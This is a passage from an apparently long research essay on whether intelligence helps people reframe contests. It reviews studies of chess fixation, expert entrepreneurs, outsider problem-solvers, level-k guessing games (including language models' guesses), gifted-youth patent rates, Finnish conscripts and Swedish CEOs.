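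*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), a separate eye-movement study, included positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. So fixation seems to be most dangerous when the familiar approach works fairly well. A shop owner who makes a modest profit from discounts may never consider an alternative, whereas going bankrupt would give them good reason to. If this holds beyond chess, inventive moves should work best against opponents whose habits still work fairly well.

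The chess researchers did not test anyone's intelligence, so their experiments show that resistance to fixation rises with skill, but not whether it rises with g. They attribute the grandmasters' flexibility to knowledge, arguing that players with more patterns in memory, organised in finer detail, are more likely to recall the rare solution in the few seconds they spend looking. Intelligence may have helped the grandmasters acquire that knowledge, but the experiments can't show how much.

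### Whether expertise entrenches thinking

These results conflict with the common belief that expertise makes thinking less flexible. The management scholar Erik Dane argued in 2010 that as people master a field, their picture of how it works becomes more stable, and they find it harder to adapt or to produce radically new ideas. He thought a changing environment, or attention to matters outside the field, could reduce the problem. The psychologist Robert Sternberg had earlier named "increased rigidity" as one of the drawbacks of expertise.

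The chess results are more favourable to experts. Ordinary experts were rigid, but more expertise apparently reduced that rigidity. Anyone who compared only candidate masters with beginners might have missed this. An organisation whose specialists keep overlooking better options could therefore benefit from better specialists as well as from outsiders.

The evidence for entrenchment comes mostly from a different kind of test. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment by Frensch and Sternberg, who had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's deep structure hurt the experts more than the novices, while changes to its appearance hurt the novices more. In another study, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse at a word-association puzzle when their knowledge suggested wrong answers. A third study found that waitresses and bartenders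 were unusually bad at judging the surface of water in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite.

Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. The objection is fair if the question is whether experts are inflexible in their own field. But a person who reframes a contest is trying to turn it into a new game in which the opponent's expertise counts for less, and the bridge experiment is a small model of that. The experts still beat the novices under the altered rules, so reframing may shrink an expert's lead without reversing it, at least when the new game resembles the old one.

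Both findings can be true. Deep knowledge helps people find a better move under the existing rules, and it loses some of its value when somebody changes those rules. We can't tell from either finding who will think of changing the rules, so it is better to watch people whose job involves creating new markets.

### Founders who change the question

The management scholar Saras Sarasvathy asked 27 expert entrepreneurs to think aloud while they planned a new business. They had founded an average of seven companies each, taken at least one public, and built businesses with annual revenues of at least $200 million. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compared their transcripts with those of 37 MBA students who did the same task.

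The product was an imaginary computer game about running a company. Participants first had to say who might buy it and how they would find that out. They then received survey results for three groups of customers (young adults, older adults and educators) and had to choose whom to sell to, at what price and through which channels.

Most of the students accepted the survey figures, picked one or more of the three customer groups, and followed the textbook steps for reaching them. The founders often redefined the problem. Twelve of the 27 founders proposed customers outside the three groups, compared with 2 of the 37 students. Together the founders identified 28 distinct markets, while the students identified 12 despite being the larger group. About half of the founders rejected the market research outright, while nearly all the students accepted it. One founder planned to skip the research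 and start selling before the product existed.

Sarasvathy calls the founders' way of thinking effectuation. Founders start from their means (who they are, what they know and whom they know) rather than from a goal, and ask what they could do with them. They then talk to people who might join in. Each person who commits money or skill, or becomes a customer, adds to the means and may also change the goal, and the cycle starts again. A founder who knows a buyer at a toy chain might therefore end up with a different product from one who served in the army. Founders also tend to ask how much they can afford to lose, whereas students look for the largest expected return. Of the 27 founders, 24 brought up money or cost, 108 times in all, compared with 16 of the students, who brought it up 27 times.

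MBA students are an awkward comparison because they lack experience and their courses teach the opposite method. Dew, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, therefore gave the task to 34 experienced executives from multinational firms. The executives usually began by asking how big the market was. If it looked large enough, they planned to capture it, and if not, they started again with another market.

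| | 27 founders | 34 executives |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct new markets, whole group | 28 | 19 |
| New markets per person | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose at least one of the three given groups | 22 | 33 |
| Reasoned from their own knowledge, interests or contacts | 13 | 3 |
| Considered partnerships | 15 | 8 |

Founders and executives differed greatly in how much they reasoned from their own means, but the difference in new markets per person fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Founders' ideas also went further from the brief, to gifts, toy shops and the military, while executives' ideas tended to stay close to education and retraining.

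The two comparisons are not fully independent because both use the same 27 founders. On average, the founders were also 14 years older than the executives and 27 years older than the students. A more serious problem is that all the founders had succeeded, and founders who failed may have had the same habits. Nobody found out whether the military would have bought the game, either. The evidence shows that successful founders reframe problems more readily than managers do, but it doesn't show that their reframings are better.

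Neither study measured intelligence. Two thirds of the founders had graduate degrees, and the students and executives were presumably well above average in intelligence too. A gap in IQ probably doesn't explain why almost none of the students looked beyond the three groups, since the task wasn't intellectually difficult. More likely, the founders were less inclined to accept a question as given, either because of their experience or because of the temperament that leads people to found seven companies. We can't tell which from the data, because nobody tested the founders before their first venture.

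If the habit comes from experience, people without that experience might still be able to learn it. Sarasvathy (2024) writes in *Effectuation* that effectuation has become a basis for educating entrepreneurs and managers. But teaching might make intelligence matter more. In the experiment with household objects that Benedek and colleagues described, fluid reasoning predicted creativity more strongly among people who had learned a method for getting unstuck. Once everybody knows to question the brief, the remaining differences may depend more on how well each person does it.

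### Outsiders who win problem contests

Founders can question a brief because they have seen many briefs, while outsiders may question one because they never learned the usual way of thinking about the problem. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical method of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the prize board, believed the solution had to come from astronomy. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building an accurate clock.

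Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, tell this story and test the idea on modern data. They studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. Twenty-six firms posted 166 problems, most of which their own laboratories had failed to solve. Up to 80,000 scientists could see the problems, 993 people submitted solutions, and the firms declared 49 problems solved. The judges did not know who had submitted each solution.

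In a survey, 320 people who had submitted solutions, including 39 winners, rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). The researchers adjusted for hours of work, familiarity with similar problems, and people's choice of which contests to enter. Those further from the field were more likely to win, but the effect was small. Each step along the scale raised the chance of winning by an estimated 3.3%, which was only marginally significant. When the researchers left out people who had worked in teams, the relationship was not statistically significant.

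Jeppesen and Lakhani also treat women as outsiders, because the scientific establishment has often excluded them. Of the 32 women in the survey, 7 had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men. The women's rate was about twice the men's, though this is based on very few people.

Outsiders also need expertise to solve a field's problems. About 65% of the solvers had PhDs, and the people most likely to win were specialists with few scientific interests. Nearly three quarters of the winners based their entry partly or wholly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Winners also reported working 112 hours on average, compared with 33 for the losers. The successful outsider was therefore typically an expert in another field who recognised that a known method would fit, such as the physicist who used principles from electromagnetism to solve a difficult chemical engineering problem.

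The contests were also unusually favourable to outsiders. Companies do not post problems that their own chemists can solve in a week, so the standard approach had already failed on most of the problems on the site. The paper acknowledges that firms may also have preferred entries that looked different from their own failed attempts. Insiders would probably win easily if the sample included every problem the firms had faced. Outsiders seem most useful after insiders are stuck, much as restructuring is most useful after an impasse.

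Nobody tested the solvers' intelligence, and so many of them had PhDs that even a good test would have covered only a narrow range of ability. The results do show that a person's position relative to a field, and not only their effort, can affect whether they find a new approach. A brilliant chemist who has never studied electromagnetism can't borrow a method from it. Intelligence might help someone learn a second field or notice that two problems have the same structure, but the contest data don't show how much.

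They also show that a crowd can be inventive even when most of its members are not. On average, about 240 people examined each problem and 10 submitted a solution, though most problems still went unsolved. Any one outsider is unlikely to have the right method, but someone in a large group may. A strategist facing a more intelligent opponent could ask many people, as the companies did, if the problem can be made public. In a war or a takeover battle it often can't, because describing the problem would warn the other side.

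## Anticipating an opponent

A shop owner who wants to surprise a rival has to predict what the rival will do, while the rival may be trying to predict her. Economists study this with games simple enough to show how many steps ahead each player thinks. More intelligent players tend to think further ahead, but within a fixed game, thinking further ahead helps only up to a point, which depends on the opponents.

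### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who pick at random will average about 50. Someone who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, or 33. Someone who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and someone who expects 22 should guess 15.

Level-k reasoning is a model of this process in which a level-k player makes the best response to opponents they assume reason at level k-1. Level 0 players choose at random. In *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), each level guesses two thirds of the guess one level below, so level k guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The guesses shrink towards 0 as k rises. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only their own. Perfectly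 logical players who knew that all the others were perfectly logical would guess 0.

A guess of 0 loses when ordinary people play. In 2005 the Danish newspaper Politiken ran the game for its readers, and 19,196 people entered. The average guess was about 33, so the winning number was about 22.

| Level | Expects the others to guess | Guess | Distance from 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | 50 on average | 28 |
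| 1 | 50 | 33 | 11 |
| 2 | 33 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Reasons to the end | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The readers' average equaled the level-1 guess, so the best guess was one level higher. A reader who reasoned all the way to 0 would have been twice as far from the best guess as one who took a single step.

Someone who can reason to 0 can still guess 22 if she judges the crowd correctly, or something much lower if she is playing against game theorists. If she thinks half the players will average 50 and half will guess 33, her best guess is about 28. Reasoning more deeply therefore stops helping in a fixed game unless she also has an accurate model of her opponents, so winnings could level off with intelligence even if reasoning ability kept rising.

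### Thinking too far ahead

Experiments that measure players' intelligence find both the benefit and the overshoot. In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2024), 141 students played in fixed groups of three for 5 to 10 rounds. The target was 70% of the average guess, and each round had a $6 prize. The students saw everybody's guesses after each round, and the average guess fell from 44 in the first round to between 5 and 6 in the tenth. They then took a test of fluid reasoning and a test of judgment about ways of handling awkward situations at work.

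The average student reasoned at about level 1.6, and students who scored one standard deviation higher in fluid reasoning went about 0.3 levels deeper. But in the later rounds they were also more likely to guess below the best response to their opponents' actual choices. Students did this in 12% of all later-round choices, and each standard deviation of fluid reasoning added about 3 percentage points. Better judgment reduced the rate by about the same amount. Gill and colleagues suggest that some able students had worked out that the logic leads to 0 and found it hard to imagine opponents who had not. This is a guess, since nobody asked the students what they expected the others to do.

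Some people at the lower end of cognitive ability may not anticipate their opponents at all. Fehr and Huck (2016), in *Who knows it is a game?*, found a threshold in cognitive ability below which players guessed anywhere from 0 to 100, whatever they believed about the other players' ability. Players above it avoided numbers over 50 and adjusted their guesses strongly to those beliefs. Strategic thinking therefore seems to begin at this threshold, unlike the one proposed in the debate about creativity, above which intelligence supposedly stops helping.

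AI models have had similar trouble judging their opponents. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave the two-thirds game to 28 language models available in October 2025. Twenty-one of them guessed lower when told they were playing AI models instead of people. They typically guessed 0 against other AI models and 20 against people, which would have been very close in the Danish contest. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, did not adjust consistently, and one typically guessed 0 against everybody. However, no people played, and the models may have been repeating what they had read about a famous game. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes another experiment, in which models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they expected too much logic from human opponents.

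### Reading other minds

Fluid reasoning helps a player work out the best reply to a given move. Predicting the move also takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (2022), Fé, Gill and Prowse measured both abilities in more than 700 children and then had them play games for tokens they could exchange for school supplies or vouchers.

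The 730 children were aged 5 to 12 and came from five schools in Santander, Spain. For theory of mind, they listened to stories and answered questions about what the characters believed or wanted, including what one character thought about another's beliefs. For cognitive ability, they took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning in which they had to pick the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers compared each child's scores with those of children the same age. The two scores correlated at only 0.28. If that figure holds for adults, the best guess for a person with an IQ of 130 is that they read other minds better than about 71% of people. (Noise in the tests probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is.)

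In the main game, two children each asked for 1 to 6 tokens and received what they asked for. A child who asked for exactly one token fewer than their partner received 10 extra. Asking for 6 is the obvious choice and counts as level 0. The best reply to 6 is 5, the best reply to 5 is 4, and so on. Each child played five times against unknown children from the same school, and nobody learned the results until the end.

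| Tokens requested | Level | Share of choices | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 18% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 19% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 19% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 17% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 14% | 2.3 |

Thinking one step ahead earned the most. Thinking two steps ahead earned slightly less than not thinking ahead at all, because too few opponents were thinking just one step ahead.

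Both abilities weakly predicted the most profitable choice. An increase of one standard deviation in either raised the chance of asking for 5 by just under 2 percentage points, about as much as being a year older. For theory of mind, this effect was only marginally significant. The evidence was stronger when Fé and colleagues compared children whose theory of mind was above the median for their age with the rest, and found them 5 percentage points more likely to ask for 5. By age 11, fewer than 8% of choices were at level 0, close to the 6% found among adults in a similar game.

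The children then learned whether another child in their school year had scored above or below average on Raven's test, and played once against that child. Among the older half of the children, 28% asked for 4 tokens (level 2) against a high scorer, compared with 19% against a low scorer. They apparently expected a cleverer opponent to think one step ahead, and so thought two steps ahead themselves. The younger half did not clearly adjust their choices to their opponent's score.

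The last game tested whether children respond to intentions. One child divided ten tokens, and the other could then give one back. In one version, the first child could either split the tokens equally or keep eight. In the other, the first child could either split them equally or keep only two. An equal split is generous in the first version and selfish in the second, though the other child receives five tokens either way.

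Of the 207 children who received an equal split, those with better theory of mind were more likely to reward it when it was generous. The gap between the two versions in how likely children were to give a token back was 14 percentage points larger for each additional standard deviation of theory of mind, and about 6 points larger for each additional year of age. The estimated effect of cognitive ability was close to zero, but an effect of 10 points in either direction would also fit the data. The result is good evidence that theory of mind matters here, but weaker evidence that intelligence does not.

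Fé and colleagues also analysed a group of people born in south-west England in the early 1990s who had taken tests of IQ and theory of mind at age 8. The theory-of-mind test measured how well they recognised emotions in faces. Both scores predicted better social skills, more education and fewer children in early adulthood, but only IQ predicted higher wages in their early twenties.

Adults competing for money also seem to benefit from both abilities. Bernard, Nagel and Levine (2021), in *Strategic Intelligence*, measured participants' skill at solving abstract problems and anticipating competitors, then had them compete for cash in experimental markets. The combination of the two predicted profit. Surprising a rival may depend on theory of mind even more than these games do, because it requires knowing which moves the rival hasn't considered.

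### Intelligence in repeated games

Most real rivals meet more than once, and the best strategy may then involve cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied repeated play mainly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 48 points if they cooperate and 25 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

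A player who defects against a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points immediately. If the partner never cooperates again, the player earns 23 fewer points in every later round, or about 69 fewer in total on average. A player who thinks only about the current round will still defect.

Proto and colleagues tested university students' fluid reasoning and, without telling them why, put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions. Each student played with a series of partners. Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the high scorers' rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap came from low scorers who defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated. The researchers compare this to goal neglect, in which people know a rule but fail to apply it.

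High scorers were not simply nicer, since cooperation was generally low in both groups when the chance of another round was only 50%. Both groups cooperated almost from the start in a game with no short-term reward for breaking an agreement. Intelligence mattered most when players had to resist a small immediate gain to protect a larger later one. The same restraint could help someone who invents strategies. For example, a shop owner who has launched subscriptions may have to resist matching her rival's next discounts.

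When high and low scorers played in the same sessions, their earnings converged, so the more intelligent players did not seem to profit at the others' expense. But the players had not been told who had scored high or low. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less able. Coordination also broke down in a version of another game, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Knowing more about an opponent can therefore hurt both players if one of them uses the knowledge to press for an advantage.

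### Games that let players add a move

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the list of moves. A player could guess any number from 0 to 100, or ask for 1 to 6 tokens, or cooperate or defect, but could not add a move. In the token game, a useful addition would have been a deal in which one child asked for 6, the other asked for 5, and they shared the winnings. Together they would get 21 tokens, or 10.5 each, compared with an average of 6.8 for the best choice on the list. The rules prevented such deals by keeping partners anonymous, so a child who thought of one would have scored no better than a child who didn't.

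These games therefore measure how well people anticipate opponents within a contest, not whether they can reframe it. Proto and colleagues suggested that intelligent players might think of more strategies, but thought that most students could easily see the sensible ones in games as simple as theirs. They concluded that finding such a difference would require different participants or a different kind of game.

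To study added moves, researchers could let players send messages, transfer tokens and propose actions that the instructions neither mention nor forbid. A referee who did not know anyone's test scores would decide what effect each proposed action had, using principles set in advance. Before play, opponents would privately list every move they expected, so that the researchers could tell a surprise from a good choice among familiar options. Each player's score would be the amount they earned beyond the best result available from the listed moves.

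The researchers would also have to avoid telling most players that there was a new move to find, though they could tell a comparison group. If intelligence predicted success only in the comparison group, that would mean intelligence helps people search for a new move but not notice that one is possible. Each player would have to play many different games, because a single success could be luck. The researchers would also have to measure theory of mind and relevant experience, to separate their effects from those of intelligence. About 200 players would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and the final score. Finding out whether the relation changes at high IQs would take far more players, including several hundred with IQs above 130.

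## Invention at the top of the ability range

Studies using laboratory games rarely include several hundred people with IQs above 130, but psychologists in the United States have followed thousands of such people from childhood, and economists have matched Finnish men's patents to the IQ tests they took as conscripts. Patents measure real invention more directly than laboratory tasks such as listing uses for a brick. In both countries, the chance of holding a patent rises with ability up to the top of the measurable range, though most exceptionally able people never hold one.

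### Telling the top 1% apart

On a bell curve, the top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156. That gap is slightly wider than the one between an average IQ and 120. Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, writes that over a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%.

Ordinary IQ tests and school tests have too few hard questions to measure differences among the most able people. Two very able 12-year-olds may get 49 and 50 answers right out of 50, and that gap could as easily come from a careless slip as from a difference in ability.

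American talent searches therefore use a harder test. They invite children of about 12 or 13 who score in the top 3% on school tests to take the SAT, a college entrance exam for students about five years older. Its mathematical and verbal sections each have a maximum score of 800. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) report that the children's scores spread out much as those of high-school seniors do. Two children who tied on the school test might score 450 and 700 on the same SAT section.

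These differences seem to be real. Lubinski recounts a 1928 study that followed two groups of 8-year-olds for three years, one with IQs around 145 and the other around 165. The higher-IQ group learned noticeably more in reading, arithmetic and science, even though the achievement tests were too easy to measure everything some of its members knew.

### Precocious children as adults

Most of the evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers plan to follow participants for 50 years. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes an analysis by Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow of 2,409 participants, all in the top 1% of ability. About 25 years after taking the SAT, the participants had together earned 817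 patents and published 93 books.

Park and his colleagues looked at the level of each person's scores and at their tilt, meaning whether the mathematical or verbal score was higher. People with a mathematical tilt achieved more in science and engineering, and people with a verbal tilt achieved more in the humanities. Eighteen participants had tenure-track posts (academic jobs that can become permanent) in mathematics or science at the top 50 American universities. At age 13 they had averaged 697 in mathematics, and the lowest of them had scored 580, which is better than over 60% of all students who take the exam. These eighteen were less than 1% of the 2,409 participants, so although a score of 700 made such a career more likely, it was still unlikely.

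Park and colleagues (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, grouped 1,586 people from the top 1% by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. This let them test whether high scorers owe their patents to credentials, since a good score can lead to a good graduate school, and a doctorate to a job in a laboratory where people file patents. Within each group, the share of people with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their mathematics score from about 25 years earlier. Lubinski adds that the pattern held when the researchers also allowed for university prestige.

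In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (2006), Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues followed a more select group, 380 people in the top 1 in 10,000, who had scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section before age 13. By an average age of about 34, 52% had a doctorate in research, medicine or law, compared with about a quarter of the study's top-1% cohorts from the 1970s and 1% of the general population. Of the whole group, 14.5% held at least one patent, as did 19.0% of those who had qualified through mathematics, compared with about 1% of American adults.

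Psychologists at Duke University's talent search later found 259 people who had met the same standard as children. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports that by age 40, 37% of them had doctorates and 9% had patents. Both figures are far above the national rates but well below those of the original group, who were also younger when counted. The original group's higher rates may be due to chance, or that group may have included more people with a mathematical tilt. Either way, it is safer to expect a patent rate of around one in ten than one in five.

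People in the top 1 in 10,000 of ability also differ greatly in what they achieve. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed up 320 of the original group at about age 38. Seven people had brought in nearly $20 million of the group's roughly $25 million in research grants, and one person had made 500 musical productions, more than half of the group's total. Intelligence can't account for much of this difference, since all of them had extremely high scores.

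Career choice accounts for some of the variation in patenting. Lubinski and colleagues compared the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American science, engineering and mathematics programmes. The former students were very able but had not been selected for a one-in-10,000 score in childhood. Of these, 26.6% had patents, a higher rate than among the people who had qualified for the top group through mathematics. Working in a field where patents are common apparently made up for a lower ability ranking. Among those who had qualified through mathematics, men were also more likely than women to have patents (20.1% against 9.1%).

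### Volunteers and extra schooling

The children in the talent searches had volunteered to take a college entrance exam at age 12, with their parents' permission, so they probably had ambitious families as well as high ability. This selection exaggerates the contrast with the general population, in which 1% of adults have patents. It matters less for comparisons within the talent searches, because both low and high scorers were volunteers. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* also cites random samples of gifted people in which the findings within the top 1% held up.

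Extra schooling is a more serious problem. Children who reached the average score for college-bound seniors received invitations to summer programmes, where they typically finished a full high-school course in three weeks. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes a study of how many such opportunities in science and mathematics talented students had before college. Those who had more of them later earned more patents, doctorates and university tenure, even after the researchers made some allowance for mathematical ability. Part of what looks like the effect of a high score may therefore be the effect of the courses it opened up. (The keenest students may also have sought out the most courses, in which case the courses get credit for the keenness.)

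A better test would cover ordinary people who had not volunteered and had not been selected for a summer course by their scores. Finland has the records needed for such a test.

### Finnish conscripts

More than three quarters of Finnish men in each birth cohort do military service, and all conscripts take a two-hour intelligence test, mostly at around age 20. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues matched the scores to tax and census records and to European Patent Office applications. Their sample contained about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, including 4,754 inventors. They mainly used the visuospatial part of the test because schooling seems to affect it least. This part resembles the Raven's puzzles that the Spanish children solved.

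The top 5% of scorers included 19% of the inventors, so about 5.1% of the men in this group had invented something, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The likelihood of being an inventor rose more steeply at higher scores, and men at the extreme top were five to six times as likely to be inventors as men in the middle.

IQ predicted invention more strongly than a father's income did once Aghion and colleagues allowed for other family differences. In the raw figures, income seemed to matter at least as much. Men whose fathers had the very highest incomes were about ten times as likely to invent as men whose fathers had the lowest. But well-paid fathers also tend to have more education, better jobs and sons with higher IQs. When the researchers allowed for all of these, having a father in the top 5% of incomes instead of the bottom fifth added only 0.7 percentage points to a man's chance of inventing,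 while being in the top 5% for IQ instead of slightly below average added 3.5 points.

The father's income still mattered, even in a country with low inequality and free universities. The researchers estimated that a man from the poorest fifth of families had to rank about 30 percentiles higher in IQ to have the same chance of becoming an inventor as a man of slightly below-average IQ whose father's income was in the top 5%.

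A good home might separately raise a boy's IQ and his chance of becoming an inventor, which would make IQ seem to matter more than it does. Aghion and colleagues checked this by comparing brothers born no more than three years apart, in a sample of about 82,000 men. Brothers usually share parents, a home and a family income. Within families, being in the top 5% for IQ still added 3.2 points to the chance of becoming an inventor, so very little of the advantage comes from what brothers share. The comparison can't rule out other differences between brothers. The one with the higher IQ may also be more curious or have had a better teacher.

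IQ and family income also reinforced each other. Having a father in the top 5% of incomes instead of the bottom fifth added 2.1 percentage points to a man's chance of inventing if he was in the top 5% for IQ, and 0.6 points if he was not. Aghion and colleagues conclude that Finland loses inventions because some of its most able boys grow up without enough support. The pattern would also appear if the two advantages multiplied each other's effects, as the components of strategic invention may do.

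The father's income seems to work mainly through education. Its interaction with IQ was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the extra benefit that very intelligent men get from an advanced degree in science or engineering. Such a degree predicted inventing far better than any other variable. A master's added about 10 points and a doctorate about 22. Comparing men with the same education reduced the advantage of a top-5% IQ from 3.5 points to 1.6. More than half of the advantage is therefore associated with the degrees that intelligent men earn. The rest remains among men with the same degree, much as it did in the American study.

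### From patents to strategy

Many patents cover minor improvements, and the average Finnish application named two inventors, one of whom may have contributed very little. But Aghion and colleagues found a similar relation between intelligence and inventing when they used the number of citations to a man's most-cited patent, and when they counted only inventors whose patents were in the top 5% for citations. This suggests that intelligence doesn't mainly help people file trivial patents. Citations partly reflect fashion, but they also show that other people found an invention worth building on.

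Going from technical invention to strategy is a much bigger step. A shop owner's competitors try to anticipate what she will do, and a chemist faces nothing like that from a chemical reaction. In the guessing games, thinking further ahead stopped helping once players had overshot their opponents, a problem that inventors in a laboratory don't have. A new subscription scheme also depends on customers trusting the shop, whereas a new alloy works no matter who owns it.

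The difference between mathematical and verbal ability is another reason for caution in applying the patent findings to strategy. Even among people in the top 1%, whether they were stronger in mathematical or verbal ability predicted the fields in which they achieved something. Among the Finnish test scores, those from visual puzzles, which suit engineers, best predicted patents. A politician who wins by changing the issue on which people vote probably relies more on verbal ability and on understanding what others are thinking. No study covered here shows which balance of abilities suits strategic invention, so it may rise with ability more or less steeply than patents do.

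Aghion and colleagues ran the same analysis for doctors and lawyers. IQ accounted for 66% of the variation their model could explain for inventors, but 8% for doctors and 5% for lawyers, for whom parents' education counted for much more. The models explained less than 2% of the total variation in each case, partly because all three occupations are rare. If strategic success is more like getting into law than like inventing a circuit, intelligence may matter less for it than these patent data suggest. But the visual puzzles may understate lawyers' intelligence, and becoming a lawyer doesn't require inventiveness.

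A few people in the American data had more strategic roles. Of the 320 people whom Kell and colleagues looked up, 14 had founded companies and two were vice presidents at Fortune 500 firms. Their job titles don't show whether any of them reached those roles by reframing a contest.

### A straight line that looks like a curve

The Finnish curve steepens towards the top, which could reflect either a steady or an accelerating rise in inventiveness. An accelerating rise would have alarming implications for minds far above the human range.

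The chance of filing a patent could rise faster and faster with IQ even if people's inclination to invent rises in a straight line. This would happen if only people whose inclination exceeds a very high threshold ever file one. Most people of average IQ would be so far below the threshold that ten more IQ points would put hardly any of them above it. More people with high IQs would be just below it, so the same ten points would put many more of them above it. Plotting the data by percentile, as Aghion and colleagues do, exaggerates the upward bend, because going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 IQ points, while going from the 90th to the 99th takes about 16.

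A rough calculation shows how well a straight-line relationship between IQ and the inclination to invent fits the data. It assumes that both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, and it uses each country's overall patent rate.

| Group | Share with a patent | Share that a straight line predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish men outside the top 5% for IQ | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Finnish men in the top 5% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
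| American top 1 in 10,000, Duke group, by age 40 | 9% | 12% |
| American top 1 in 10,000, original group, at about 34 | 14.5% | 12% |

The correlation of 0.3 was chosen to fit the Finnish men, so the close match in the first two rows proves little. The American groups are a fairer test, and the prediction falls between them. Both groups would have been above the prediction if the inclination to invent rose faster at higher IQs, and far below it if the inclination stopped rising at IQ 120. The comparison is crude because the American groups were mostly male, had volunteered, and still had years left to patent something, but it suggests that a modest linear correlation is enough to explain inventiveness at the top of the ability range.

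Larger studies of ordinary outcomes had similar results. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, which pooled the four American and British cohorts, measured how much better a curve fits the relation between ability and outcomes such as education, work and health than a straight line does. On average, the curve explained an additional 0.1% of the differences between people, and most of the larger bends did not reappear in another cohort or a later survey. For job performance, Gladstone and Barrett cite a meta-analysis in which only 5% to 6% of studies found a non-linear relation with ability. However, these samples include few people of extremely high ability. Of the 48,558 people in the four cohorts, only about five would be in the top 1 in 10,000.

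The figures for university careers are less consistent. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found that 4.1% of people in two of the precocious-youth cohorts had tenure at a major research university about four decades after their tests. The figure was 4.3% at age 40 in the Duke group, who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, and 7.5% at about 38 in the original top group. The older cohorts had had more time to get tenure, which may hide a real advantage for the highest scorers. Still, the Duke figure doesn't suggest that tenure rates rise sharply among the highest scorers.

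The data favour a steady rise in invention up to about the 1 in 10,000 level of ability, but they stop there, so these studies would not show a plateau or an acceleration above that level. Even the SAT is too easy for some 12-year-olds. Kell and colleagues report that the 21 members of their group who took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics before they turned 13.

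Patents become steadily more common as ability rises, but they remain uncommon even at the top. About 95% of the Finnish men in the top 5% for IQ and 85% to 91% of the Americans in the top 1 in 10,000 had no patent. And 81% of the Finnish inventors came from outside the top 5%, because there are so many more people there.

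## Intelligence among leaders and top earners

Unlike most patent holders, executives, politicians and senior officers have usually beaten rivals to get where they are, so their test scores are more relevant to the question about strategy. These leaders are more intelligent than average but rarely exceptional. Their average intelligence can't show that intelligence stops helping beyond a moderate level, although some people infer this, including in debates about AI. Data on the heads of large Swedish companies suggest that it keeps helping.

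### Swedish chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, matched the military test scores of 1.3 million Swedish men to company records for 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of them ran a company with at least five employees at some point in those years. At 18, each man had taken a cognitive test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial puzzles and technical understanding. A psychologist had also interviewed him and scored his social maturity, energy, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, which together the paper calls noncognitive ability.

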